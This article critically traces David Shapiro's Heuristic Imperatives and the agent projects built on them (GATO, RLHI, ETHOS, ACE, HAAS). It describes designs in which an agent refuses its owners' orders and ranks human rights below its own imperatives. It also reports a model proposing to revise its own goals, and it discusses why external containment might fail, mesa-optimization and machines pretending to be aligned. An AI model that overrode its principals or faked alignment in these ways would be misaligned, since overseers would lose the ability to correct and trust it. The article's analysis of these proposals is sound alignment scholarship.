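# David Shapiro's Heuristic Imperatives: three principles for autonomous AI agents

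## 2021 to 2022: the first version and the book Benevolent by Design

The Heuristic Imperatives are three goals that David Shapiro proposed for autonomous AI systems: reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding (his 2023 wording adds "in the universe"). He offers them as goals for machines that have become too capable for people to control. Shapiro is a former systems engineer who became known for his YouTube tutorials on AI. He discussed the goals in the Futurati Podcast episode *Could heuristic imperatives solve the AI alignment problem?*.

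That question belongs to alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend and ensuring that those goals are good. It is far from settled whose goals those should be. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, lists human preferences and moral theories as candidates, along with the question of what to do where preferences differ. The "control problem" is how people can keep a machine more capable than themselves from doing harm. This is hard partly because people can seldom state an objective completely and correctly, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A more capable machine may do more damage when it pursues a badly stated objective.

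Shapiro's proposal depends on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. A developer can give a language model a goal in ordinary English, such as "reduce suffering", without first turning it into a formula. Developers can also change how an existing model responds by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. An autonomous agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions with little human direction. *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (Shapiro, Li and colleagues, 2023) described giving such agents a capacity for ethical reasoning as still "an open challenge" two years after Shapiro's first attempt.

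### From GPT-2 to a fine-tuned model

Shapiro traces the goals to a bad answer from GPT-2, a language model that the AI company OpenAI released in 2019. In *Introducing RAVEN*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, he recalled giving the model short scenarios and asking it for actions. When one scenario stated that many humans live with chronic pain, GPT-2 produced "Euthanize all humans that are in pain". He concluded that a machine able to generate any idea at all needs a moral framework, and he wrote the three goals to provide one.

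He called them "core objective functions". In machine learning, an objective function is a quantity that a program is meant to maximize or minimize. He built the goals into Raven, a prototype assistant that ran on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and described that work in his first book, *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture*. The book was out by 5 August 2021, when Shapiro announced it on the forum (daveshapautomator, 2021, *Coming Soon*).

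Until then, Shapiro had put the goals in the model's instructions. In October 2021 he tried to build them in through training, by fine-tuning "curie", one of the smaller GPT-3 models. The new model's name includes the date 23 October 2021. He published the training data and code in the GitHub repository *Core Objective Functions*, under the username daveshap.

A user supplies a text describing any situation, which might be a chat, a Reddit post, a news article or a medical note. Underneath, the user types the name of one goal and a colon, and the model continues from there in a fixed pattern learned from Shapiro's training examples. It describes how the situation bears on the goal, guesses at the causes, then suggests what could change.

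In Shapiro's own example, the text comes from someone who is confused about how to apply to college and asks for help. The goal below it is "Reduce suffering:". The sample output first states that the speaker is suffering because they do not know how to apply. It then offers possible reasons, such as lacking a mentor or adviser or being the first in the family to go to college. The advice is to ask trusted friends, family or teachers and to consider coaches and counselors who specialize in applications. The output ends by saying that the person may also be anxious and might benefit from some self-care.

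The output reads as sensible advice. Nobody had defined "suffering" for the model, yet the output stretches the word to cover a student's confusion and gives roughly the advice a school counselor would give. But the student asked a practical question and mentioned no distress. A model that has learned to find suffering in whatever precedes the words "Reduce suffering:" will find it even when the text mentions none.

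The fine-tuned model only writes a paragraph, so the demonstration does not show whether the goal would govern a system's conduct. In *Implementing Core Objective Functions for safe, benevolent, and trustworthy AGI*, Shapiro explained that a developer adds this paragraph to a chatbot's "internal thoughts", the running text that the chatbot uses to decide what to do next, which pushes it toward prosocial behavior. The chatbot may or may not follow this advice. The demonstration also did not involve weighing goals against each other, because each request in this format contains only one.

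Shapiro reported "early success" and expected the model to disagree with destructive wishes such as acquiring weapons, but he acknowledged that the dataset was "somewhat limited". He went further in his description of the repository: "The Core Objective Functions are the solution to the Control Problem." He published no test results there to support this claim.

### The case against outside control

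Shapiro (2022) sets out the argument behind that confidence in *Benevolent by Design*, a book devoted to the three goals. The six words in its subtitle, *Six words to safeguard humanity*, are the goals themselves. Barnes & Noble Press, the bookseller's self-publishing service, published the 170-page paperback on 26 February 2022. Shapiro also posted the introduction on the OpenAI forum, in *Benevolent By Design is NOW AVAILABLE*.

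Shapiro starts from the trend of machines overtaking people, first at arithmetic, then at chess, and later at protein folding. (He dates the chess defeat to 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue won a single game against Garry Kasparov; it won a match in 1997.) He expects the trend to continue through military strategy, engineering and science until machines surpass every human ability. He also thinks nobody will stop it, because nations are racing one another to build such a machine.

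Shapiro then argues against relying on containment. A machine that can outthink the best human minds will sooner or later get around any barrier they build, so "mechanistic constraints and digital leashes will eventually fail". Safety therefore has to come from what the machine itself wants. Its makers must give it principles that it would believe in, choose to keep, and use to correct itself indefinitely. "The best dog is the one who needs no leash," he writes. He exempts ordinary tools such as microwaves, which don't need moral convictions. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that equals people across intellectual tasks and, he expects, soon surpasses them.

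Shapiro presents his claim about containment as a precaution, writing that "for the sake of caution" people should assume that a superior intellect will not stay contained for long. That assumption is reasonable, but his conclusion goes beyond what it supports. Constraints that eventually fail may still hold for years, and in that time the makers could find out whether the machine has the values they meant to give it. Shapiro adds that humanity gets "only one shot at this". If so, a mistake in the values would be permanent unless somebody could still intervene, which is a reason to keep the constraints in place for as long as they work.

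A larger gap is that the introduction explains why a machine ought to want to keep its principles but offers no method for making it want to. Fine-tuning, which Shapiro had tried a few months earlier, changes what a model writes. A solution to the control problem would have to show that fine-tuning can also give a model a commitment that lasts as the model becomes much more capable.

### Why three goals

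GPT-2's answer about chronic pain shows the problem with a single goal, since killing everyone in pain does reduce suffering. Shapiro says on the homepage of his Raven AGI project that the surest way to end suffering is to "eradicate all life". Any one goal, he writes, "can go haywire", so each goal serves as a check on the other two, and Raven may take only actions that satisfy all three.

Shapiro grounds the first two goals in biology. Living things from single cells to blue whales flee harm, and they also seek to thrive, as when a bird builds a nest or a person buys a home. Raven cannot suffer, so the first goal supplies the aversion to harm that animals have naturally. Both goals extend beyond people, and Shapiro holds that humans cannot prosper unless nature does. The first goal alone would permit extermination, but the second rules it out because dead things do not prosper. The third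 goal, understanding, adds another barrier because knowledge is lost with every human life. It is the only goal that applies to Raven itself, which can learn but cannot suffer or prosper. As a useful side effect, Shapiro expected that a machine that has to satisfy all three goals at once would tend to choose small, incremental actions.

The scheme rules out extermination, at least in theory, but how it handles ordinary cases is less clear. Pain relief for a dying patient, for example, reduces suffering but adds very little to anyone's prosperity or understanding. A strict reading of the rule rejects such treatment, while almost any decent act can pass under a loose one. Raven relies on GPT-3 to decide which reading applies.

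A member of the forum pressed Shapiro on this in the RAVEN thread, asking how the other two goals would block euthanasia. The same person then ran a small test with GPT-3 set to return roughly its most likely text. With all three goals in the prompt, the model proposed a "pain-free vaccine". With only the goal of reducing suffering, it proposed a "painless vaccine". With no goals, it produced an unrelated sentence about the National Institute on Drug Abuse. Stating a goal seems to have kept the model on the task, but adding the second and third goals barely changed the answer. One prompt cannot settle the matter, and Shapiro replied that he never meant to base a moral decision on a single output. He planned a loop in which the model would raise questions about a statement, answer them, write a new statement from the answers and begin again.

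He later ran a simpler loop and published it as *AGI Alignment Experiments*. Each run began by telling the model that it was RAVEN, an AGI that could do anything. One version of this identity included the three goals, another had the single goal of maximizing humans' future freedom of action, an idea from the scientist Alex Wissner-Gross, and a third had no goals. In each of twenty rounds, the model wrote its "thoughts", summarized everything so far, and continued from the summary. Shapiro ran each identity once on a basic GPT-3 model and once on a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

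| Identity | Basic GPT-3 model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Three goals | Stayed on the subject of AGI and its goals | Stable, repetitive statements about the value of life |
| Freedom of action | Drifted into fiction and a book review | Settled on gathering data to predict the future |
| No goals | Boasted of its own power | Settled on helping others |

Shapiro concluded that, on the basic model, only the three goals gave a stable result. The samples he published partly support this. With no goals, the basic model repeated that it was the best and most powerful, while with the three goals it kept returning to suffering, prosperity and understanding. In its last sample, however, from the twentieth round, the model proposed revising the goals and wrote that the third "should not mention prosperity at all". The prosperity goal is supposed to stop the machine from ending suffering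 by ending life, so this sample is a poor example of a machine choosing to keep its values.

In the right-hand column, the instruction-trained model settled on helping people even when it had no goals, so its good behavior in the first row may come more from OpenAI's training than from Shapiro's six words. It is hard to conclude more from a single run per cell, and, as with the fine-tuned model, the results are only text, not actions.

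### A new name and an open question

In that write-up, Shapiro was already using two names for the goals. He explained in another forum thread, *What is a heuristic imperative?*, that he changed the name because "core objective functions" was "inaccurate and vague", while "heuristic imperatives" was distinctive and much more accurate. He did not elaborate, but the old name does not fit the goals well, because an objective function yields a number and Shapiro's three phrases do not specify how to compute one.

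The new name drew objections too. One person replied that Shapiro might be misusing "heuristic", which suggests a pragmatic, slightly makeshift principle to act on until a proper theory comes along. Another gave psychologists' definition, a quick shortcut that usually produces a good-enough decision. Both senses fit three short phrases in plain English reasonably well, but they are awkward for a principle that is supposed to bind a superhuman machine forever.

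The first critic's more serious complaint was that Shapiro had not defined suffering or prosperity. Shapiro expected the meanings to emerge, but the critic found that no help because every politician or pundit could endorse both goals "yet do nothing".

Shapiro answered that the conversation had moved to a new paradigm, in which "ChatGPT4 has a far more nuanced understanding of this than you or me". OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so he gave this answer some time after the book. On this view, a written definition would only be a worse version of what the model has already learned from its training text. He had argued similarly in an earlier thread, *Ideas of what to do with GPT-3*, writing that no universal definition is required and that an AGI is free to explore what the three words mean for each individual.

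Shapiro has a point about competence. In the college example, a much weaker model applied "suffering" sensibly without a definition, and any definition short enough to write down would probably have served the student worse. But the critic was asking what the goals commit anyone to, and a model can use the words well without settling that. Russell, who also doubts that people can write objectives down correctly, wants the machine to remain uncertain about its true objective. Shapiro leaves the words just as open but lets the machine interpret them. If the machine then concludes that it has reduced someone's suffering and that person disagrees, the person has no agreed meaning to appeal to.

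## 2023: how the imperatives are meant to work, and the future they were to bring

In the list that daveshap published in 2021, each goal was a two-word phrase. In 2023 Shapiro added "in the universe" to each, so the first, for example, became "reduce suffering in the universe". He offers no definitions, so how the imperatives are interpreted depends heavily on these few words.

### The wording

Shapiro and colleagues explain the verbs in their paper on the ACE framework, a design for autonomous agents. They choose "reduce" and "increase" because these allow for trade-offs and limits, and reject "minimize" and "maximize" as absolutist. If a machine takes "minimize suffering" literally, its target is zero suffering, which a universe without living things would meet. To reduce suffering, it only has to leave less than there was before, which it can do by helping one patient.

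Even the softer verb "reduce" permits killing everyone in pain, since that would also leave less suffering than before. Protection against GPT-2's answer therefore has to come from the other two goals. The distinction between "reduce" and "minimize" also did not last long. GATO's *Heuristic Imperatives*, part of a plan that Shapiro and a group of volunteers launched the same year, explains the first imperative as an instruction to AI systems to "minimize harm".

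The phrase "in the universe" sets the scope of the imperatives. Suffering covers all sentient beings, including animals. Prosperity covers the well-being, flourishing and even economic growth of "all life forms", and understanding covers knowledge and wisdom in people, other living things and machines. Humans are therefore one kind of beneficiary among many, which Shapiro and colleagues accept. They suggest also giving an agent the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, ranked below the imperatives.

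They offer two reasons for that ranking. The first is that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg placed universal ethical principles at the top of his stages of moral development. The second is that putting human needs above nature's sets people against the nature they depend on. The first reason is weak, because a theory of how people's moral reasoning matures does not show that a machine should override a right. Rights are most useful to a person when somebody has a good reason to set them aside. An agent that ranks them second could set them aside whenever it judged that the rest of the universe would gain enough.

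The three imperatives are not ranked. The machine is meant to follow all of them at once and balance them, as people balance their own needs. This is looser than the rule for Raven, which could take only actions that satisfied every goal. Under balancing, a large gain in prosperity might excuse some suffering, and critics soon asked how a machine should weigh the imperatives.

Shapiro and colleagues write that "experiments show that nuanced wording is crucial for large language models," but they give no data for this and cite no study, and their section on validation only proposes tests. Shapiro's earlier runs with Raven compared three goals with one goal and with none, so they don't test the effect of wording. Language models do respond to small changes in a prompt, so the general claim is plausible. Someone could test the narrower question of whether "reduce" produces safer conduct than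 "minimize" by giving a model the same scenarios under both wordings.

### A rule of thumb and a duty

The meaning of "heuristic" changed along with the wording. In 2021 daveshap had called the goals "heuristic", meaning that they were learning algorithms. By 2023 Shapiro used the word in its ordinary sense, for a rule of thumb that usually works but is sometimes wrong. An "imperative" is a command or principle that one must follow. So a heuristic imperative is a rule that the machine must always follow, although it learns from experience how to apply it.

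This partly answers the complaint in *What is a heuristic imperative?* that "heuristic" sounds makeshift, because the obligation is permanent even though the method is provisional. But Shapiro also wants the machine to adjust its understanding of the imperatives as it reflects on its past performance. A machine that revises what "suffering" means can change what the imperatives require without changing their wording, and Shapiro gives no way to tell a better understanding from a worse one.

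Shapiro presents the imperatives as a combination of four things that philosophers and psychologists usually keep apart:

- **Inner motivation.** The goals drive the machine from within, much as needs drive a person. Shapiro and colleagues fault Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics for lacking this force.
- **Duty.** Deontological ethics judges an act by whether it follows moral rules, whatever the consequences.
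- **Virtue.** The machine should develop traits such as empathy, fairness and responsibility.
- **Outcomes.** Teleological ethics, also known as consequentialism, judges an act by its results.

Shapiro and colleagues call this a "both/and" approach. In their example, "Reduce suffering" can be both a principle to act on and a state of the world to aim for.

Duties are useful to a moral theory largely because they forbid some acts even when the results would be good, such as killing one patient to save five others. A duty to reduce suffering does not forbid such acts, because it only requires bringing about a result. The declaration of human rights does contain such prohibitions, but in this scheme the imperatives override it. In practice the mixture looks much closer to consequentialism than its description suggests.

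### Three ways to install the imperatives

The easiest method is to put the imperatives in text the model reads while it runs. The forum post *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment* does this with a single instruction. Before giving the AI any other goal, the user tells it that it is "an autonomous AI chatbot with three heuristic imperatives" and lists the imperatives.

Shapiro and colleagues develop the same idea into a constitution, a written statement of principles that guides an AI system's behavior. People can read a plain-text constitution to see which principles the system has. Hundreds or thousands of models can also read the same text, just as a country's citizens live under one constitution. Shapiro and colleagues warn that training the principles into a model can produce a "mesa-optimizer", which in Shapiro's use is a model that has learned a different, easier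 goal in place of the intended one. For instance, a model trained to reduce suffering might learn to stop people from mentioning it.

Writing the constitution in plain text only partly avoids the problem. The model's behavior also comes from training, and if the model learned a stand-in goal there, that goal may affect how it interprets the constitution.

Shapiro still pursued training, in a project on reinforcement learning with heuristic imperatives (RLHI). In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward for some outputs and gradually produces more like them. AI companies commonly base the reward on human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers. In the video that introduced GATO, quoted in the blog post *Shapiro's GATO, a rare attempt at community action to Align AI*, Shapiro argued that human feedback gives models what people want, which is often very different from what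 people need. RLHI would aim at "what all life needs".

The project called for two models to take over the raters' work. A discriminator would label each action as fitting the imperatives or not, and a comparator would pick the better of two actions. For a village with a polluted well, for example, the discriminator might reject closing the well without providing other water, and the comparator might rank a filter above a weekly delivery of bottles.

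The work had three phases. The first was to prepare training data for the two models. The second was to test them on "standard candles", a set of established prompts for measuring performance. In the third, the trained models would label new data, and developers would train further models on it and see whether their judgment improved. Shapiro called this loop a "flywheel" of perpetual self-improvement.

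Any starting set of scenarios covers only a small part of what an autonomous agent might meet, so much depends on the quality of what the loop adds. *gato-toolkit*, open-source software inspired by GATO, shows how developers could produce more scenarios. It prompts a language model to invent them, from trivial personal problems to global disasters, and to propose an action for each. The model can then pick the action that best fits the imperatives, or evaluate an action by its consequences. The toolkit's developers labeled it unstable and experimental.

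In both the toolkit and the flywheel, whatever produces the answers also judges them. If the first discriminator wrongly approves of deceiving patients to spare them worry, for example, it will label new examples the same way, and the next model will learn the error as if it were correct. More rounds would make the models more consistent but not more correct. Catching such errors requires a check from outside the loop, which human raters provide, though imperfectly.

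The training aimed for "axiomatic alignment", in which a model treats the imperatives as fundamental truths and reasons from them without evaluating whether they are right. GATO presents such models as less likely to deviate from the imperatives as they continue to learn. If training could produce this property, it would supply the lasting commitment that *Benevolent by Design* called for.

Shapiro's third method is for systems that lack the imperatives. A developer would attach a separate "plug and play" module that supervises the system and judges its behavior. This is practical because a developer can add a supervisor even to a model that only its maker can retrain. But it fits poorly with the book's case against outside barriers, because a module attached to a machine with other goals is itself an outside barrier. The method could work while the supervisor is about as capable as the system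 it watches. If the system becomes more capable than that, by Shapiro's own reasoning, only the first two methods could help.

### Many models that check one another

Shapiro accepted that a model can learn a stand-in for the intended goal, that this can be hard to spot in its output, and that individual models will always be "blackboxes", so he looked for safety in the system around them. RLHI was to include at least four specialized models, called the Motivator, Discerner, Evaluator and Forecaster. The Motivator designs actions, and the other names suggest that those models judge an action, assess it and predict its results. If one of the four has learned a stand-in goal, the others should detect that its output does not fit. Shapiro and colleagues likewise recommend that, in the long run, an agent's moral judgments come from an "ensemble of experts".

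Engineers use redundancy in much the same way, and it works well when the parts fail independently. Three altimeters from different makers are unlikely to show the same wrong height. Models that learned from the same scenarios, with labels from the same discriminator, are much more likely to share a mistake, so agreement among four of them would be poor evidence that they are right. Shapiro calls for diverse models and GATO calls for varied training data, which should help. How much it helps depends on how often the models fail together, and measuring that would have been a good use of the project's second phase.

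RLHI does not appear to have published any results. The project described its tests but reported no scores, and neither GATO's materials nor *gato-toolkit* includes any. There is no evidence that a model trained this way judges actions better than the model it started from, or that the flywheel ever completed a cycle.

### The GATO framework and its utopia

Shapiro's plan for spreading the imperatives, the Global Alignment Taxonomy Omnibus (GATO), went much further than the experiments. He introduced it in 2023 as the "crowning achievement" of his own work and that of the community growing around him. He saw no prospect of stopping the spread of language models and did not want to call for a moratorium. He advised people to "ride this wave" and make sure that the models had the right goals.

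The wave was meant to end in utopia. On its home page, GATO promises "a new era of peace, stability, abundance, and prosperity for all", and elsewhere its contributors describe an unprecedented era of prosperity, understanding and reduced suffering. The second description is the three imperatives fulfilled. Neither description covers who would govern, who would own the machines, or how people would spend their time.

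The contributors are equally vague about the alternative. They mention "potential cataclysms" without describing any, but they worry about misaligned or malicious AI systems, a single entity dominating AI, and closed models that nobody outside the company can inspect. So in a bad future, presumably either nobody or very few people would control the machines.

GATO has seven layers between the present and utopia, each broader in scope than the one before.

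| Layer | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| 1. Model alignment | Free datasets, tests and papers for training models on the imperatives |
| 2. Autonomous systems | Agents that evaluate and correct their own conduct and can work with one another |
| 3. Decentralized networks | Groups of aligned systems that exclude or shut down misaligned ones |
| 4. Corporate adoption | Ethics committees, internal policies and oversight inside companies |
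| 5. National regulation | Laws that require the imperatives, with tax breaks and grants for adopters |
| 6. International treaty | A research body that member states fund in proportion to their GDP |
| 7. Global consensus | Agreement on AI ethics, built through teaching, media, conferences and local movements |

Volunteers around the world would form independent groups called "GATO Cells", with no central office in charge, and anyone could contribute at whichever layer suited them. The layers are supposed to reinforce one another. Free datasets would make aligned models easy to adopt, and as more chatbots and agents used such models, the imperatives would become better known and more developers would choose them.

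The first two layers are ordinary technical work, and a small group of volunteers could make a start on them. The third, which is stranger, relies partly on blockchains, which are records that many computers keep jointly. The imperatives would be part of the rule those computers use to reach agreement. A blockchain works because every computer can check a transaction against a fixed rule and get the same answer, but no such check exists for whether an action reduces suffering in the universe. The computers would have to collect judgments from language models and count them as votes, which brings back the problem of models that share a mistake.

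The sixth layer has a different gap. It proposes an international body modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but gives that body no power to inspect or forbid a country's AI systems. States joined CERN because sharing the cost gave them research facilities that few could afford alone, and members can still do other physics at home. The body GATO describes would likewise pool money, share equipment, train researchers and publish its results. Even if its research were very good, every government would remain free to build machines with other goals.

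The blogger who quoted Shapiro's video had worked on policy at local, national and international level, and thought the plan became shakier with each layer. The blogger pointed to the repeated failures of the UN climate conferences and doubted that governments could discuss, agree on and enact such measures in time. The blogger was otherwise positive, and called GATO the best-thought-through set of proposals they had come across.

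### Whether everyone would want the same goals

Nobody in this plan can compel a company or a state to take part, at least at first, so the plan depends on companies, governments and machines each finding it in their own interest to adopt the same three goals. GATO gives an argument for each group.

Companies would reduce their legal and financial risks, stay ahead of regulation, attract staff and customers, and stand out from competitors as responsible. These are real motives, and adding three sentences to a prompt takes little effort, so many companies might agree. But most of the benefits come from being seen to adopt some respectable set of principles, whether or not it is these three and whether or not the company's systems act on them. The forum critic's remark about politicians who endorse such goals "yet do nothing" applies to companies too. The advantage of standing out also shrinks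 as competitors sign up, and staying ahead of regulation is a reason to choose the imperatives only if governments are likely to require them. The first layer also includes a fight against closed-source AI, which is the business of some of the companies that the fourth layer is meant to win over.

Governments would gain growth, jobs, security, a better-trained workforce and an edge in the global market, though not every country can have an edge. A deeper problem is that the imperatives apply to all beings "in the universe". A government that buys an AI system for its army or its trade negotiators wants the system to favor its own citizens, but a system that followed the imperatives would give foreigners, and foreign animals, the same consideration. The more faithfully it pursued the three goals, the less useful it would be for national advantage, which is one reason governments want it. States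 sometimes accept such limits when they can verify that their rivals accept them too, but GATO's treaty layer has no provision for verification.

For machines, the argument rests on "strength in numbers". Aligned systems would support one another and isolate the rest, cutting off machines with other goals from partners and resources. Even a selfish machine would then have a reason to cooperate. This is probably the most interesting idea in the plan, but it works only if aligned systems are already in the majority and can recognize a machine that is only pretending to be aligned. A selfish machine has a reason to profess the imperatives, which is easier than holding them, and it loses that reason once it is strong enough to manage alone. A majority of machines with bad goals could also use the same mechanism to isolate the few that aimed to reduce suffering.

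## 2023 to 2026: agent software built around the imperatives

GATO's second layer called for agents that evaluate and correct their own conduct. A small team built an early version in the spring of 2023, and Shapiro and others soon published more ambitious designs. Each project gave the imperatives a specific place in its software, which makes it easier to see what effect they would have there, but almost nobody measured whether they had that effect.

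### ETHOS, a checker beside the agent

ETHOS is a program that checks another AI system's output against the imperatives and rewrites it. It began as an entry in a hackathon, a short contest in which teams build software. The entry's slides, Team Cogark's *Evaluating Trustworthiness and Heuristic Objectives in Systems* (2023), are dated 30 April 2023. The code, published as *ETHOS*, runs as a small server on the user's machine, and any chatbot or agent can send text to it. The developers also supplied a modified version of BabyAGI, an early agent that writes its own task list and works through it. This version sends its outputs to the server for "verification and correction".

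Suppose BabyAGI is asked to cut a clinic's costs and proposes canceling all follow-up appointments. A "Heuristic Check Agent" judges whether the proposal fits the imperatives. A "Heuristic Reflection Agent" evaluates it and writes a version that fits better, perhaps replacing routine visits with phone calls. A "Comparator Agent" then picks the better result, returns it to BabyAGI and logs the response in a database. The database started with 2,500 scenarios and responses from Shapiro's RLHI project. It stores text by meaning, so the clinic's proposal should bring up similar medical cases for the agents to consult.

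This is a working example of the "plug and play" module that Shapiro wanted for systems without the imperatives. The agent receives the correction before its next step. A second reading can catch careless mistakes even when the same model writes and checks the output.

But ETHOS evaluates one output at a time, and an agent can do harm through steps that each look innocent. Collecting names, finding addresses and drafting a friendly letter are ordinary tasks, but together they could make up a fraud. Rewriting is also risky when the output is a fact, because a checker meant to reduce suffering might soften a bad diagnosis until it is no longer true. The imperative to increase understanding should count against that. And because the Comparator's choices go back into the database, a bad choice can guide later ones, as in the RLHI "flywheel".

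The developers describe ETHOS as "ensuring that AI systems remain aligned with the goals of humanity", but neither the slides nor the code's documentation includes any measurements. The team could have run a simple test by giving BabyAGI the same objectives with and without the server and asking people which outputs were better.

### The ACE framework

ETHOS checks an agent from outside, while the Autonomous Cognitive Entity (ACE) framework, which Shapiro and colleagues published in October 2023, builds the imperatives into the agent itself. It divides an agent into six layers, an idea borrowed partly from the layered model that engineers use for computer networks, and puts the imperatives in the top layer. Instructions pass down through the layers and reports pass up. One of the paper's two examples is Jeeves, an imaginary household robot.

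| Layer | Its job | In Jeeves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aspirational | Holds the agent's principles and judges its conduct by them | Ranks service to the family below the imperatives |
| 2. Global Strategy | Fits the mission to the agent's surroundings | Detects clutter and an unhappy family, and decides to tidy |
| 3. Agent Model | Tracks the agent's abilities, limits and memories | Records that it can wash dishes but can't repair wiring |
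| 4. Executive Function | Plans tasks, resources and responses to risks | Plans a cleaning routine, or asks permission to hire a repairer |
| 5. Cognitive Control | Chooses the next task and switches when one fails | Schedules the cleaning around the family and its own charging |
| 6. Task Prosecution | Carries out one task at a time | Vacuums, folds clothes and phones contractors |

The Aspirational Layer holds a constitution in plain text. The imperatives come first, then "secondary frameworks" such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, then an optional mission statement for the agent's job. Jeeves's mission is to serve its owners obediently and place "their interests above all else". Since the imperatives outrank the mission, Jeeves would politely decline an order that conflicted with them and explain why.

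That ranking causes more trouble for another mission the paper recommends, a legal assistant that must "zealously advocate" for its client. The imperatives cover everyone, so the assistant would also have to care about the opposing side's suffering and prosperity. Human lawyers manage this conflict with detailed rules on what an advocate may do for a client. The three general imperatives don't include such rules, so the model would have to work them out case by case.

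The Aspirational Layer has no direct contact with the outside world. It receives read-only information about the layers below, and it can evaluate both the agent's overall output and the messages that pass between layers. It sends missions and moral judgments to Global Strategy, which incorporates them into its plans. It has the highest privilege in the system and can change any other layer. Shapiro and colleagues contrast this with the human brain, which a fight-or-flight response can "hijack". They say their design removes the Freudian id, so the agent has no "base instincts".

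Separating the judge from the planner is sensible, because a system working to finish a task is badly placed to evaluate whether the task should be done. But the claim about instincts is too strong. The layers rely on language models, which have habits from their training, such as flattering users or inventing facts. Adding a constitution in a layer above the models doesn't remove those habits.

The top layer also depends on the information it receives through Global Strategy, and the lower layers pass up only what is significant. In the paper's example, Cognitive Control reports a moral dilemma about which task to do next, much as a person might leave dinner to rescue a kitten from a predator. Cognitive Control can report the dilemma only if it recognizes it. If it treats vacuuming outside a sick child's room as purely a scheduling question, the question may never reach the layer that holds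 the imperatives.

The imperatives have surprisingly little effect in the paper's own examples. One example concerns Bob, a character in the video game *The Sims 4*, whose mission is to have a large, loving family. The six layers plan his courtship in detail, including flowers, compliments and a restaurant he can afford. Bob's top layer contains the imperatives, but nothing in the plan depends on them. Jeeves, the other example, does have a rule for refusing orders, but never receives an order it should refuse. The paper ends its account of Jeeves by praising its "ethical principles of cleanliness and safety", neither of which is in its constitution.

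In their abstract, Shapiro and colleagues refer to implementation strategies that "have been tested and observed in industry", but they later acknowledge that the full model "has not been implemented yet". The tests they propose include Atari games to measure competence, a simulated home, staged attacks, mathematical proofs, and surveys of whether users find the agent trustworthy. None of these tests compares an agent with the imperatives to an otherwise identical agent without them, which would be the most direct way to find out what the imperatives contribute.

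The public repository, daveshap's *ACE Framework*, listed personal companions, game characters, digital employees and robots as likely uses. The developers of AgentForge, a toolkit for building agents, wrote a demonstration for ACE, but reported in *Using ACE Framework*, a GitHub discussion, that ACE "takes a lot of tokens to run properly" and had "too much overhead to be practical". Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and developers usually pay for each one. ACE uses many of them because a single decision may involve several layers, each with its own instructions and context to process.

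The AgentForge developers, who had hands-on experience of ACE, expected the design to become interesting once models were faster and cheaper. Until then they recommended placing ETHOS between the language model and the agent's memory, which would have kept the moral check and dropped the hierarchy around it. Models have since become much cheaper, which weakens the objection about cost. jayfalls's *ACE Framework Documentation* describes a later attempt to build a version of the framework that runs entirely on a user's own machine. That project has 258 recorded code changes but no published evaluation.

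### HAAS and its Supreme Oversight Board

Shapiro's next design applied the same idea to many agents. He started the Hierarchical Autonomous Agent Swarm (HAAS) in late 2023, using OpenAI's new tools for building agents. The design text appears in *David HasselHAAS*, a variant by another developer, yenif. A Supreme Oversight Board sits at the top of the hierarchy, made up of six agents modeled on Captain Picard, Socrates, King Solomon, Gandhi, Marcus Aurelius and Tony Stark. The board's mission is the three imperatives, word for word.

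The six members debate in a chat room, where they receive status reports from the rest of the swarm. They create "Executive Agents", which turn the board's decisions into plans and create specialized agents. An agent can create others only one level below itself, can terminate any of its descendants, and can't give them more authority than it has. The board can overrule any agent. The imperatives therefore directly guide only the board, and their influence on an agent four levels down depends on how well each level in between passes them on.

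yenif's version also has "filters", which restrict what an agent's tools can do. For example, a filter might confine an agent to the files in one folder. An agent that hands a tool to a subordinate can add filters but can't remove any. These look like yenif's own addition, since SourcePulse's *OpenAI_Agent_Swarm*, a summary of the original project, describes agents only in terms of functions, knowledge files and instructions. Filters are exactly the kind of "digital leash" that *Benevolent by Design* expected to fail. They are probably also the most dependable safety feature in the design, because they work whether or not the agent cares about suffering.

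Programmers built only a small part of this. SourcePulse describes a demonstration in which the user has one agent create a tool and then talks to another agent that uses it. Programmers seem never to have built the board. A request on the project's GitHub page, *BOUNTY*, offered a reward for building, testing and documenting the first one.

One reply to that request warned that a board made of copies of one model with the same prompt may share mistakes and "agree to nonsense", a problem that also affects RLHI's team of models. The commenter suggested using models with very different training, or prompts that express the same core ideas but justify them from unrelated schools of thought. The cast of Picard, Socrates and the others partly does the latter. But if a single model plays all six parts, a lively debate could make their agreement look more independent than it is. Another commenter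 asked roughly how much the bounty was worth.

Work on HAAS soon stopped. MeshKore's directory entry *OpenAI_Agent_Swarm* (2026) gives 16 February 2024 as the last date of activity. The project was popular, though. Ecosyste.ms' *OpenAI_Agent_Swarm* counted 3,067 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again, and 396 forks, which are copies made by other users. These numbers reflect interest in agent swarms but don't show whether the mission at the top would have changed what the agents did.

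### Tools for testing and scoring

Two smaller projects came closer to measurement. The *gato-toolkit* can invent scenarios, compare actions, and break a chosen action into tasks for an agent to carry out. *Heuristic Imperatives Assessment Framework* (HIAF), which jormeijer published on GitHub, proposes a way to score a model's answers to difficult scenarios.

Each HIAF scenario has weighted criteria. In the sample file, recognizing harm has a weight of 0.9 and evaluating the effect on prosperity has a weight of 0.7, with space to justify each number. Scores on the separate criteria could show that a model favors one imperative over another. The weights are useful because somebody has to state in advance how much each imperative matters in a given case, and other people can dispute the number. Shapiro leaves that weighing to the model. But HIAF stopped after seven recorded changes, and jormeijer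 published no scores for any model.

### A constitution file for Clawdbot

From 2024 Shapiro wrote mostly about "post-labor economics", his theory of how people will get income and power once machines do most of the work. Personal Learnings' *David Shapiro*, an annotated index of 297 issues of his newsletter, calls this theory his "flagship contribution". According to the index, he argued in an article of 1 January 2024 that the real catastrophe is people's loss of economic agency rather than a "Skynet-style" disaster. The imperatives were a response to machines beyond human control, so this change in focus may help explain why the software projects faded.

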